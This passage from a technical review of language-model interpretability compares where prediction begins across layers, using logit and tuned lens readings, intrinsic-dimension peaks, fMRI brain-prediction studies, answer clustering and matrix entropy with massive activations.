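Automatic thresholds can also fail completely. In one distilled model with 1.5 billion weights, the KL rule puts the change at 0.75 on HellaSwag and at 0.07 on school maths. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their lens-based measures are somewhat unstable.

Under another definition, prediction begins at the layer where the logit lens stops returning the input token and starts returning the next one. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (2026) puts this change at about layer 17 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B.

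When prediction begins seems to depend less on how hard the problem is than on how the start of prediction is defined. Hu and colleagues found little difference between everyday reasoning and competition mathematics, and Csordás and colleagues found no sign that harder problems use later layers. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) reports that models commit to wrong answers slightly later than to right ones, but most of the correlations are below 0.3.

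Curth and colleagues partly disagree. They gave models short stories about family relations and asked how two people were related, which required combining 2 to 10 links. In all the models, the logit lens gave family words a high probability from about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In several larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier on the easier stories than on the harder ones. They suspect that Hu and colleagues missed this effect by averaging over many answer tokens.

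Training can move the boundary too. When Curth and colleagues retrained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on these stories, family words became readable much earlier, though the models lost their general language ability. Making small adjustments to only the attention weights left the depth at which these words became readable about the same. The number of layers therefore doesn't determine where a prediction becomes readable. Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, found that the position of the relevant document in a long prompt also affects how many layers pass between the first correct guess and a stable answer.

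| What changes | Models | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Determiners first become the top guess (tuned lens) | Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B | About 0.16 |
| Entropy starts to fall (logit lens) | Five families | About 0.5 |
| Layers stop affecting later tokens | Llama 3.1 70B | About 0.5 |
| Freezing earlier tokens becomes harmless (capitals) | Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B, Yi-6B | About 0.5 |
| Layers change from cancelling to strengthening | Qwen 2.5 family | Mostly 0.56 to 0.75 |
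| Content words first become the top guess (tuned lens) | Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B | About 0.6 |
| Input token gives way to next token (logit lens) | Gemma-2-2B | About 0.65 |
| Family words become readable (logit lens) | Five families | About 0.67 |
| First token of a longer fact becomes the top guess (tuned lens) | Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B | About 0.78 |
| KL divergence falls below half its maximum (logit lens) | Qwen 2.5 family | Mostly 0.75 to 0.95 |

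Some of these rows mark the start of a change and others its near completion, so we shouldn't expect them all to agree. Turning points in measurements averaged over many tokens mostly fall between 0.5 and 0.7 of the model's depth, or layers 16 to 22 of 32. Token type shifts the boundary by more than that range, with determiners and content words about 15 layers apart. An intrinsic dimension estimate normally mixes the two, because Cheng and colleagues' sequences can end just before either kind of word.

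A geometric landmark anywhere in those seven layers would therefore be compatible with the middle boundary. The end of the ID peak, at about layer 20 in four of Cheng and colleagues' five models, falls within that range. The peak starts at layer 6 or 7, which is much too early for the average token but close to where determiners become predictable.

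## OPT and Pythia: intrinsic dimension, brain prediction and next-token loss together

Most of the comparisons so far take layer numbers for geometry from one paper and layer numbers for prediction from another. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, measured both in the same models. They also measured how well each layer's activations predict the brain activity of people listening to stories. They concluded that a model first builds an abstract description of the text and then turns it into a prediction, and that the peak in intrinsic dimension marks the changeover. A follow-up, *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026), covers more models and recordings but leaves out some of the original evidence.

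### Predicting brain activity from one layer

Three people each listened to about 20 hours of English podcast stories in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity. The scanner recorded each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue, every two seconds.

For each word in the stories, Cheng and Antonello gave a model that word and at least 256 tokens of preceding text, and recorded the activations at every layer. For each layer, they fitted a linear map from the activations to the activity of each voxel. Blood flow lags behind the words, so the map used activations from two, four, six and eight seconds earlier. A layer scores well if its map's predictions correlate with the recorded brain activity.

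They did this for OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B, OPT-13B and Pythia-6.9B. At each layer they also estimated the intrinsic dimension with GRIDE, using 10,000 20-word passages from the Pile, and measured the next-token loss (average surprisal) with a tuned lens. Only the brain scores therefore depend on the stories, since the dimension and the loss were measured on general text.

Unlike Belrose and colleagues, they fitted each layer's correction in the tuned lens to match the final layer's vector rather than the final probabilities, and they used only 8,000 passages. In Pythia-6.9B, each output number depends on 4,097 coefficients, so they had about two examples per coefficient. Overfitting probably raises the measured loss somewhat, especially in early layers, where a linear correction fits worst.

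### Where the curves peak

In OPT-1.3B, which has 24 layers, brain prediction is best at layer 17, and the next-token loss turns sharply downward at the same layer. Cheng and Antonello read this as the point where the model stops adding the kind of information the brain also represents and starts predicting the next token. They also compared layers using CKA and found that, near the ID peak, earlier layers stop resembling later ones.

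However, neither of the two curves that meet at layer 17 measures geometry. Intrinsic dimension peaks at layer 15, according to the 2026 paper, which lists the best layers for six language models. The paper also uses recordings from electrodes in nine people who listened to a half-hour podcast.

| Model | Layers | Highest dimension | Best for fMRI | Best for electrodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 12 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
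| OPT-1.3B | 24 | 15 | 17 | 15 |
| OPT-13B | 40 | 25 | 29 | 24 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 11 |

For Pythia-6.9B, the 2024 paper puts both the intrinsic dimension (ID) peak and the fMRI peak at layer 13. The one-layer difference hardly matters, because the ID peak is uncertain by more than that in some models. When Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello halved or doubled GRIDE's scale, the peak stayed at layer 13 in Pythia-6.9B but ranged from layer 23 to 26 in OPT-13B and from layer 11 to 16 in Pythia-410M.

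In the two larger OPT models, fMRI prediction peaks two to four layers after intrinsic dimension does. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* also found a delay for image captions using fMRI recordings. The electrode recordings show no delay, so the delay may have more to do with fMRI than with the models.

The most useful comparison in the table is between the two families. Intrinsic dimension peaks at relative depths of 0.63 to 0.75 in OPT and 0.33 to 0.5 in Pythia. The best layer for predicting fMRI is at 0.67 to 0.73 in OPT and 0.33 to 0.5 in Pythia. The late peak in OPT-6.7B therefore also appears in the other OPT models tested, and the best fMRI layer, which is measured without using dimension, is later too. But a general delay in OPT's early processing could explain both shifts, as it could for the joining of words.

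### What a correlation across layers can show

Cheng and Antonello also correlated dimension with brain prediction across all the layers of each model, using three measures of dimension.

| Measure | OPT-125M | OPT-1.3B | OPT-13B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension (GRIDE) | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Directions needed for 99% of the variation | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
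| Participation ratio | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.85 | −0.05 |

Apart from the last figure, these correlations are high, and the paper reports a p-value below 0.001 for each. But a layer only adds to the vector it receives, so its dimension and brain score are usually close to those of its neighbours. The 24 layers of OPT-1.3B therefore provide much less evidence than 24 independent observations would.

Neuroscientists know this problem from recordings that drift over time. According to the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, Guido Meijer showed in 2021 that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain "correlated" with the price of a cryptocurrency. Meijer meant it as satire, since any two quantities that change slowly over time can appear related. Quantities that change slowly across a model's layers can appear related for the same reason.

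Two curves that each follow one cycle of a cosine wave over 24 layers, with peaks two layers apart, correlate at 0.87 whatever they measure. A correlation of 0.9 therefore adds little to the observation that both curves have one hump at about the same depth.

In all six models in the first table, the dimension and fMRI peaks are within a tenth of the model's depth of each other. Two peaks placed at random in the middle half of a model would be that close about 36% of the time. If the six models are independent, all six would match by chance only about 0.2% of the time, but if the three sizes in each family count as one model, the chance is about 13%. Cheng and Antonello acknowledge that they tested only two families and that the conclusion needs more models.

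The same caution applies to their argument that next-token prediction is not why models resemble the brain. In the 2026 paper, the loss falls steadily to the last layer, while the best layer for brain prediction is 40% to 70% of the way through. Lower loss goes with better fMRI prediction in the OPT models (rank correlations of −0.66 to −0.80), but the relation is weak in Pythia (−0.04 to −0.39). Intrinsic dimension correlates more strongly with brain prediction than loss does in every language model, although in Pythia-160M its correlation is only 0.49 and not statistically significant. The gap between the layer with the lowest loss and the layer that best predicts the brain is stronger evidence than these correlations, because if next-token prediction made a layer resemble the brain, the last layer should be the best.

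### The participation ratio

The −0.05 for Pythia-6.9B comes from a different way of counting directions. One finds the perpendicular directions along which the cloud varies, and measures the variance $\lambda_i$ along each. The participation ratio is

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

If the cloud varies equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. The ratio mainly reflects the few directions with the largest variance, so unequal variances lower it a great deal. With a variance of 90 in one direction and 0.1 in each of 100 others, the ratio is only about 1.2, although covering 99% of the variance takes 91 directions.

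In Pythia-6.9B, the participation ratio mostly rises with depth, whereas the intrinsic dimension rises and then falls. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) found that the ratio in 12-layer GPT-2-style models drops to about 10 in the middle and climbs to 70 or more at the last layer. Phase boundaries based on the participation ratio would therefore be in quite different places from those based on intrinsic dimension.

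The participation ratio may be unreliable here. Lee and colleagues found that it was lower than the intrinsic dimension, which shouldn't be possible for a count of the linear directions needed to contain the point cloud. The directions it counted covered only 60% to 80% of the variation, and Lee and colleagues chose not to interpret the ratio.

A few directions with very high variance can also keep the ratio low. If one direction has a share $s$ of the variance, the ratio can't exceed $1/s^2$. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the largest component of the vectors holds about 9% of the variance on average and up to 17% in some models. Those shares would cap the ratio at about 123 and 35. Belrose and colleagues found two very large components in Pythia-12B, so large components may also lower the ratio in Pythia-6.9B, but neither version of the brain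 study tests this.

The other linear measure, the number of directions needed for 99% of the variation, still has a correlation of 0.86 with brain prediction in Pythia-6.9B, so the match doesn't depend entirely on GRIDE. The choice of measure still matters, because geometry and brain prediction would appear unrelated in this model if the participation ratio were the only measure used.

### How Pythia's peak forms

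Cheng and Antonello confirmed that the peak in Pythia's intrinsic dimension grows during training, using nine checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B from step 1,000 onwards. The peak moved between layers before settling at layer 13, where brain prediction also came to peak. The architecture stayed the same throughout training, so it alone can't explain why the two peaks ended up at the same layer.

The reported correlation between dimension and brain prediction across layers and saved versions is 0.94. It is less informative than the movement of the peaks, because both quantities grow with training and would correlate for that reason alone.

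Early in the training of three Pythia models, the dimension measured on Lee and colleagues' generated sentences fell sharply before about step 1,000 and then redistributed among the layers, just as the models began to improve on language tests. Most of the growth that Cheng and Antonello describe comes after this change.

Cheng and Antonello write that the best layer for brain prediction moves earlier as models become larger and better trained. The later results don't support the claim about size. In OPT, the best layer for predicting fMRI is at a relative depth of 0.67 in the smallest model, 0.71 in the middle one and 0.73 in the largest. In Pythia, the smallest model has the earliest peak.

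### Dimension as a symptom

Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello tested whether high intrinsic dimension is enough to make a layer predict brain activity well. They assigned random vectors to words and passed them through random functions, which produced representations with a higher intrinsic dimension than those of the language models. Brain prediction from these representations levelled off at a correlation of about 0.04, while the best layers of the trained models exceeded 0.1. The researchers conclude that high dimension is probably a by-product of learning rich features of language.

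They also retrained part of WavLM, a speech model, to predict fMRI recordings. At the layer they targeted, brain prediction improved, the vectors held more information about word meaning, and the intrinsic dimension rose. This is the study's only direct intervention on a trained model's brain prediction, and they describe the link between these measures as causal. But in a control experiment in their appendix, they retrained the same layer to match the vectors of Llama-3-8B, and brain prediction and information about meaning increased again while the dimension did not. A layer can evidently become more abstract without a rise in dimension, so a functional boundary may not be visible in the dimension curve.

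Brain prediction is an imperfect sign of abstraction too. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) found that sentence length and position could account for the brain scores of untrained models. Two results make that kind of explanation less likely here. In the 2026 paper, the probes for altered sentences again do best near the ID peak, unlike those for surface features. Dimension also tracks brain prediction well in areas associated with language comprehension, but not in the primary auditory cortex, which processes sound.

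### Abstraction, then prediction

Cheng and Antonello explain the hump by two competing pressures. The need for a full description of the text raises both dimension and brain prediction. The need to produce a next token by the last layer favours discarding whatever doesn't help with that, which lowers both. In the four-stage scheme, abstraction would cover detokenization and feature building, and prediction would cover the other two stages, so the account concerns only the middle boundary.

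Cheng and Antonello's results do not show where detokenization ends. They used one vector for each whole word, and each scan combines everything a person heard over about two seconds, so the joining of word pieces would be hard to see. The last boundary, where residual sharpening begins, is also invisible because the loss keeps falling until the final layer, and sharpening would look like the end of the same decline.

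Rotation alone leaves the dimension unchanged, so geometry could reflect the middle boundary only if the prediction appears through more than a rotation. Oskin fitted the best rotation across the layers where the answer emerges and found that it explained only 38% of the change. The models mostly added new content, which can alter the shape of the cloud. On average, the final answer became the top prediction and remained so from about layer 9 of 12.

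The depths are harder to reconcile. The sharp turn in OPT-1.3B's loss, at a depth of 0.71, is at the late end of the range where other measurements put the middle boundary. Pythia-6.9B's dimension peaks before that range, at layer 13 (0.41). Cheng and Antonello found the same sharp turn in the other OPT models but describe the change in Pythia as more gradual, so there is no clear turn to compare with this peak. Gupta and colleagues found that content words first become Pythia-6.9B's top prediction at about layer 20, seven layers after the peak. The 2026 paper mentions neither the sharp turn nor the break in similarity between layers, even for OPT.

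## Multiple-choice questions: intrinsic dimension and the moment of decision

On ordinary text, a model's dimension curve is hard to compare with the layer where prediction begins, because a word like "the" becomes predictable about 15 layers before a typical noun. Multiple-choice questions remove most of that variation, since every prompt ends the same way and the next token should always be a letter. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) used such questions in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* to investigate whether intrinsic dimension peaks just before a model settles on its answer.

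The experiments used 28 open models with up to 13 billion weights, including GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Mistral models. The ten sets of questions covered grammar, news topics, film reviews, academic subjects, and cause and effect. In one question from COPA, a test of causal reasoning, a woman betrays her friend, and the model must choose whether the friend is more likely to send her a greeting card or cut off contact. Each prompt ends with "Answer:", and the activations were recorded at the prompt's last token.

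At each layer they applied the logit lens and compared only the scores of the option letters, so guessing gives 50% accuracy with two options and 25% with four. This removes part of the lens's bias, because lowering every letter's score equally doesn't change which letter scores highest.

### What a layer adds and what the stream holds

Joshi and colleagues estimated the dimension of two kinds of vector. Written out in full, a layer in most of these models computes

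$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + a_\ell + m_\ell,$$

where $a_\ell$ is what attention adds and $m_\ell$ is what the MLP adds. One cloud consists of the MLP outputs $m_\ell$, and the other of the residual stream $h_{\ell+1}$ after both additions.

These clouds can have very different dimensions. Suppose the stream varies in 20 directions, and a late MLP writes only along the direction that separates "A" from "B". The MLP's outputs lie on a line, so their dimension is 1, while the stream's dimension is still about 20. To lower the stream's dimension, a layer would have to cancel some of the existing variation, or stretch one direction so far that the others become negligible. A fall in the dimension of MLP outputs therefore means that what the MLPs add varies in fewer directions, but the stream itself may still vary in as many directions as before.

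Joshi and colleagues found a clear hump in the intrinsic dimension of the MLP outputs, which rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. The dimension of the residual stream changed more smoothly and was closer to monotonic. TwoNN, GRIDE and an older estimator by Levina and Bickel gave similar curves, so the hump doesn't depend on one method. But Cheng and colleagues found their high-dimensional phase in the residual stream, so a hump in MLP outputs doesn't directly replicate it.

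### When accuracy rises

On COPA, the intrinsic dimension peaks sharply, and accuracy climbs as the dimension falls. The peak appears only where a model does much better than guessing. The smallest GPT-2 gets 48.9% on COPA, close to the 50% expected by chance, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct gets 84.8%. This suggests that the peak is related to solving the task and not just to reading the text.

Joshi and colleagues write that the peak in intrinsic dimension coincides with the decision or slightly precedes it, that accuracy peaks at the layer where the dimension drops, and that on the MMLU benchmark the sharpest rise in accuracy always follows the dimension's peak. These findings can place a boundary at different layers, because the dimension can peak many layers before it finishes falling.

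The order of events is also fairly weak evidence. If the steepest rise in accuracy came at a random layer, it would follow a peak in the middle of the model about half the time. The logit lens makes a late rise even more likely, because it decodes early layers poorly. The accuracy is also measured from the residual stream, while the clear hump in intrinsic dimension is in the MLP outputs.

The results for MMLU's science and mathematics questions (MMLU-STEM) are harder to interpret. Joshi and colleagues write that the dimension curve is flatter there, that accuracy rises steadily, and that there is no prominent compression phase. They then describe a "striking alignment" between dimension peaks and abrupt rises in accuracy on MMLU. Both descriptions could be true, since a flat curve can still have a highest point and a steady rise can still have a steepest step. But if the curves are that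 flat, small errors could change the layers at which those points appear. Llama-2-7B, for example, has a final accuracy of 31.4% on these questions, only 6.4 percentage points above guessing, and with 3,018 questions the standard error at any layer is about 0.8 points.

The contrast with COPA may also be partly due to sample size. Joshi and colleagues estimated intrinsic dimension with GRIDE by comparing the distances from each point to its 20th and 40th neighbours. Forty neighbours are 4% of the 1,000 COPA questions but 1.3% of the MMLU-STEM questions, so the estimates describe the two point clouds at different scales.

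Joshi and colleagues regard their evidence as correlational. They see the order of events as a weak hint of a causal link, but they did not alter the dimension to test whether the moment of decision moved. The height of the curve also does not reliably predict performance. Among six Llama models, the correlation between accuracy and the dimension of the last layer's MLP outputs ranged from −0.72 on one set of film reviews to −0.02 on MMLU's humanities questions.

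### The exception in arithmetic

Joshi and colleagues also tested Pythia models on sums and products, using prompts such as "Q:What is 23 plus 18? A:". In the larger models, accuracy began to rise immediately after the intrinsic dimension reached a low point, which they call a reverse peak.

In both arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, the answer emerges after the intrinsic dimension has started to fall. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions climbs during the fall, whereas accuracy on arithmetic starts to climb only at the bottom of that fall.

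The measurements changed along with the task. The arithmetic curves show the dimension of the residual stream, not of MLP outputs. The scoring is also stricter, because the correct number has to outrank every other token in a vocabulary of about 50,000. A layer could rank 41 above 42 and still have zero accuracy because thousands of unrelated tokens rank above both. However, Joshi and colleagues plot this accuracy on a logarithmic scale, which makes even a rise from 0.1% to 1% easy to see. The low point therefore seems to mark the first readable traces of the answer.

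The prompts also vary much less than MMLU's questions, which range from physics to law. They differ only in two numbers and an operation. In another task, a model must complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1743 to 17" with a later year. Larger Pythia models improved at this from the earliest layers on, and their dimension curves changed little. Evidently, a model can reach some answers without the hump in dimension that accompanies multiple-choice decisions.

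### Subjects before the middle, answers after it

Doimo, Serra and colleagues did find a clear peak in the residual stream on multiple-choice questions. In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2024), they gave six Llama and Mistral models 9,181 MMLU questions from 57 subjects. They compared three conditions: the question alone, the question after up to five worked examples (few-shot prompting), and the question alone after further training on the task (fine-tuning).

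In Llama-3-8B, the intrinsic dimension rises from 2.5 after the first attention block to a peak around layer 16 of 32, then falls sharply over the next three layers. The peak is 14 for the question alone, 16.5 with five examples and 21 after fine-tuning. The curves average each pair of neighbouring layers, so the peak's position is uncertain by about one layer. On a second collection of roughly 6,700 questions, the peak is at layer 15 or 16.

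It isn't clear why the stream has a sharper peak here than in the later study, which also covered Llama-3-8B and MMLU. One difference is that Doimo and colleagues recorded each vector after the normalization step at the start of a layer. Normalization rescales every vector by its own factor, so it can change which vectors are neighbours.

They then looked for clusters of questions. The method estimates how crowded the cloud is around each point $i$ from the distance $r_i$ to its 16th neighbour:

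$$\rho_i = \frac{16}{N V_i}, \qquad V_i \propto r_i^{\,d},$$

where $N$ is the number of questions and $d$ is the intrinsic dimension from GRIDE. If density is pictured as height on a map, each cluster is a hill. The method merges two hills when the dip between them is shallow enough to be due to chance, so the researchers don't have to choose the number of clusters beforehand.

To see what the clusters represent, Doimo and colleagues compared them with the subjects of the questions and with the letters of the correct answers. Their measure, the adjusted Rand index (ARI), considers every pair of questions and counts the pairs on which clusters and labels agree, meaning that both put the two questions together or both keep them apart. It then corrects for chance:

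$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\text{agreements} - \text{expected agreements}}{\text{all pairs} - \text{expected agreements}}.$$

Suppose one cluster contains two physics questions and one law question, and another contains a second law question. For three of the six pairs, the clusters and subjects agree on whether the questions belong together. Random clusters of the same sizes would also agree on three pairs on average, so the ARI is 0, compared with 1 for a perfect match.

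When the prompt includes examples, the first half of Llama-3-8B has 60 to 70 clusters, roughly one for each subject. At layer 4 with five examples, more than 80% of the questions in 75 of the 77 clusters come from a single subject. The match between clusters and subjects reaches 0.82, compared with less than 0.27 when the prompt contains only the question. After layer 16, only 10 to 20 clusters remain in any condition.

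Repeated examples may explain the few-shot result. The examples came from a set with only five for each subject, so two five-example prompts on the same subject probably share most of their text. A model could then separate the subjects in its early layers by detecting this shared text, without representing much of the questions' meaning.

Fine-tuning has its main effect after the peak. Between layers 20 and 30 of the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, four or five large clusters contain more than 70% of the questions, and over 90% of the questions in each of these clusters have the same answer letter. The match between clusters and answers rises sharply in the middle of the model, to about 0.25. With five examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, the match stays below 0.05, although the model is about as accurate (65.1% with examples and 64.8% after fine-tuning). So a model can choose the right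 letter without forming clusters for the answers. Doimo and colleagues explain that points can lie on the correct side of a decision boundary but too close to it to form separate clusters. In the more accurate Llama-3-70B, few-shot prompting produces answer clusters almost as distinct as those from fine-tuning.

They also measured the share of each question's nearest neighbours that stay the same after fine-tuning. In Llama-3-8B, this share falls from about 0.5 to 0.3 between layers 13 and 17. Some decline with depth is expected because the residual stream accumulates changes from every retrained layer, but that alone wouldn't explain a sudden drop in the middle layers.

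This is some of the better evidence that a peak in dimension can mark the middle boundary. The peak and the change from clustering by subject to clustering by answer occur at nearly the same layer, in the same vectors and on the same questions. Both occur at a depth of about 0.5, which is also where Lad and colleagues put that boundary and where Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that earlier tokens need no further processing. However, the clusters in Llama-2-7B also change in the middle even though it has no peak in dimension, so someone looking only at its dimension curve would miss the boundary.

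### An early peak in finished answers

A third study puts the highest dimension much closer to the input. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) investigated how models represent whether an answer is correct. They used 11 models and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They supplied a correct and an incorrect answer to each question and recorded the vector at each answer's last token.

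According to their appendix, the dimension peaks at a relative depth of 0.1 to 0.2 and then declines. It also describes the decline as monotonic, from 20–55 dimensions in early layers to 8–12 at the layers where correctness is easiest to detect. In their results for three GPT-2 models, the dimension is highest at depth 0. In the largest model, it falls from 41.2 at depth 0 to 28.9 at 0.25 and 11.8 at the end. But these results are spaced a quarter of the model apart, so they could easily miss a peak at 0.1 or 0.2.

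Cho and colleagues also trained a probe for correctness at every layer and compared the directions the probes had learned. The directions fell into three blocks, with boundaries at depths of about 0.3 and 0.7, or 0.25 and 0.6 in the smaller models. Probes in the last block had an average similarity of 0.81 to one another, while probes in the first block had a similarity of only 0.18 to later probes. They interpret the blocks, in order, as extracting token features, integrating meaning and holding a stable judgement of correctness.

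Neither boundary coincides with the peak in dimension. The boundary at 0.7 is at the late end of the range where other measurements put the start of prediction. The boundary at 0.3 is harder to trust, because early probes have little to detect. One model's five-dimensional probes had an AUROC of 0.52 at the first layer and 0.92 at layer 23. A probe that barely works learns a largely arbitrary direction, which will differ from later directions whatever the model is doing. A rotation between layers could also produce a boundary here, as it could with the logit lens.

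### Why the profiles differ

| Study | Last token | Vectors | Highest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Any token in ordinary text | Residual stream | Early to middle layers, later in OPT |
| Joshi and colleagues | End of "Answer:" | MLP outputs | Middle layers |
| Doimo and colleagues | End of the prompt, before the answer letter | Normalized residual stream | About 0.5 in Llama-3-8B |
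| Cho and colleagues | End of a supplied answer | Residual stream | 0.1 to 0.2 |

The last token probably explains much of the difference in the early layers. If every prompt ends in the same colon, the vectors at that position start as a single point, at least in models with rotary position encoding. Their dimension can grow only as attention brings in information about the question. A rise up to the middle of the model may therefore reflect how many layers attention needs to bring that information to the last token. TruthfulQA's answers end in many different words, so their vectors are already spread out at the input.

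The range of possible continuations affects intrinsic dimension in the late layers. Only a few continuations make sense after a multiple-choice question, while almost anything could follow a finished answer. Cho and colleagues found that the dimension in Mistral-7B grows again near the output, from 25 at layer 25 to more than 80 at layers 30 to 32. In the multiple-choice study by Doimo and colleagues, which included a different version of Mistral-7B, no model exceeded about 22 at any layer. Cho and colleagues attribute the late growth to preparation for the output matrix. The growth starts shortly before the depth where Lad and colleagues place the last boundary, but only Mistral showed it clearly.

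The choice of estimator seems less important, since Joshi and colleagues got similar curves from three estimators on the same vectors. It could still matter for TruthfulQA because of how the questions are paired. Cho and colleagues used the Levina–Bickel estimator, which calculates the dimension around each point from the distances $T_1, \dots, T_k$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\hat d_k = \left(\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{T_k}{T_j}\right)^{-1}.$$

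They averaged the result over values of $k$ from 5 to 20. Each question appears twice, once with a correct answer and once with an incorrect one, so a point's nearest neighbour may often be the other answer to the same question. One unusually close neighbour can greatly lower the estimate this formula gives. In an idealized 20-dimensional cloud, moving the nearest neighbour to half the distance of the $k$th lowers the estimate from about 22 to 13 for $k=20$, and from about 25 to 5 for $k=5$.

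If the two answers to a question move relatively closer together as the model processes more of the context, the estimated dimension would fall with depth even if the rest of the cloud kept its shape. Estimating the dimension from only the correct answers would show how much of the decline comes from the pairing.

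## The compression valley and the first token

In many language models, matrix entropy, another common measure of shape, has roughly the opposite profile to the hump in intrinsic dimension. It falls steeply in the early layers, stays low through the middle and rises again towards the output. Researchers call the low stretch the compression valley. A single unusually long vector can dominate matrix entropy but barely affects an estimate of intrinsic dimension, which a single unusually close neighbour can distort.

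### Entropy within one prompt

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) described the valley in *Layer by Layer*. They take all the token vectors of a single prompt at one layer and stack them as the rows of a matrix $Z$. The eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$ show how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If $p_i$ is the share along direction $i$, the matrix entropy of order $\alpha$ is

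$$S_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}.$$

They mostly use the limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1, which is the familiar formula

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

Matrix entropy is zero when all the tokens lie along one line, and $\log r$ when the squared length is spread evenly over $r$ directions. Setting $\alpha$ to 2 gives the logarithm of the participation ratio, except that the average vector isn't subtracted first. Matrix entropy is therefore also sensitive to a few directions that hold much of the squared length.

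Suppose a prompt has four tokens whose vectors have length 1 and point at right angles to one another. Each direction has a quarter of the total squared length, so the entropy is $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the first vector becomes ten times as long, with its direction and the other three vectors unchanged, the first direction has 97% of the total squared length and the entropy drops to 0.16 nats.

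On Wikipedia text, Skean and colleagues found a deep dip in entropy in the middle layers of Pythia-410M. In BERT, where each token can attend to both earlier and later tokens, entropy stayed high throughout. Mamba, which processes text without attention, had a flatter curve than Pythia. The dip was deeper in larger Pythia models and deepened during training, while the earliest layers changed little after the first part of training. Skean and colleagues connect this stability with detokenization, but layers could settle early for many other reasons.

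They also used each layer's vectors as a summary of the text in 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering documents. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. They suggest that the middle layers discard noise while keeping the features that matter. But intermediate layers also did better in BERT and Mamba, which don't have Pythia's deep valley, so compression can't be the whole explanation.

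### Low entropy and high dimension in the same layers

In the four typical models that Cheng and colleagues measured, the peak in intrinsic dimension covers much of the region where entropy is usually low. The two results are compatible partly because Cheng and colleagues measured the last-token vectors of many texts, while Skean and colleagues measured all the token vectors within a single text. If all the tokens in each text had the same vector, every text's entropy would be zero, but the vectors of 10,000 different texts could still vary in 50 directions.

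However, the choice of point cloud can't explain everything. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) estimated the intrinsic dimension among the tokens of a single prompt, using 2,244 prompts of 1,024 tokens each and four models, including Llama-3-8B and OPT-6.7B. This dimension also peaked in the early to middle layers. It was on the order of 10, compared with about 40 for the last tokens of many prompts. Shuffling the tokens raised it, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that shuffling lowered the dimension across prompts, so the two peaks may have different causes.

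More importantly, the two measures treat a single long vector differently. Suppose one of 1,024 tokens is extremely far from the others. Its two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away, so the ratio of their distances is close to 1 and its logarithm is close to 0. Adding this token to a TwoNN calculation raises the estimate by only about 0.1%. But the same token could account for nearly all of the total squared length of the prompt's vectors, which would bring the matrix entropy close to zero. The first token is like this in the middle layers of most language models. Cheng and colleagues' cloud leaves out the first token because it contains only the 20th token of each text.

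### How the first token gets so large

Researchers call these extreme values massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced them through Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, counting attention and the MLP as separate blocks. One or two early blocks add enormous values to a few components of the vector. The residual stream then carries these values through the middle of the model, where later blocks typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same components. Near the output, one or a few blocks cancel the enormous values by adding values of similar size with the opposite sign. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the massive activations appear in layer 7 and disappear in layers 35 and 36.

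The MLP is the main source, as *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports. Sun and colleagues worked out how this happens in Llama 2 7B. For the affected components, the MLP's output is approximately

$$m_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot\tilde h)^2,$$

where $\tilde h$ is the normalized input, $s$ is a direction of length 1 that the affected components nearly share, and $\lambda_k$ is a large number. Normalization gives a vector with 4,096 components a length of 64. A vector that points exactly along $s$ therefore has a squared projection of 4,096, while vectors in random directions have one of about 1 on average. This is why only a few tokens develop massive activations, and why the affected components become large together.

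Skean and colleagues also measured entropy at several points inside each layer. They found only mild compression in the outputs of attention and the MLP, but a marked drop in entropy once the model had added those outputs to the residual stream. The drop probably occurs because one layer writes these massive activations to the stream, which then carries them through later layers. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes networks without residual connections in which massive activations still emerge early but largely fail to reach later layers.

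The first token also tends to become an attention sink, a token that receives much of the attention regardless of its meaning. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the head can't attend to nothing. But it can add very little to the stream by putting most of its weight on a token from which it copies almost nothing. Researchers measure how common this is with the sink rate, the share of heads that give the first token an average weight of at least 0.3 across all positions in the prompt.

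### Why one long vector lowers the entropy

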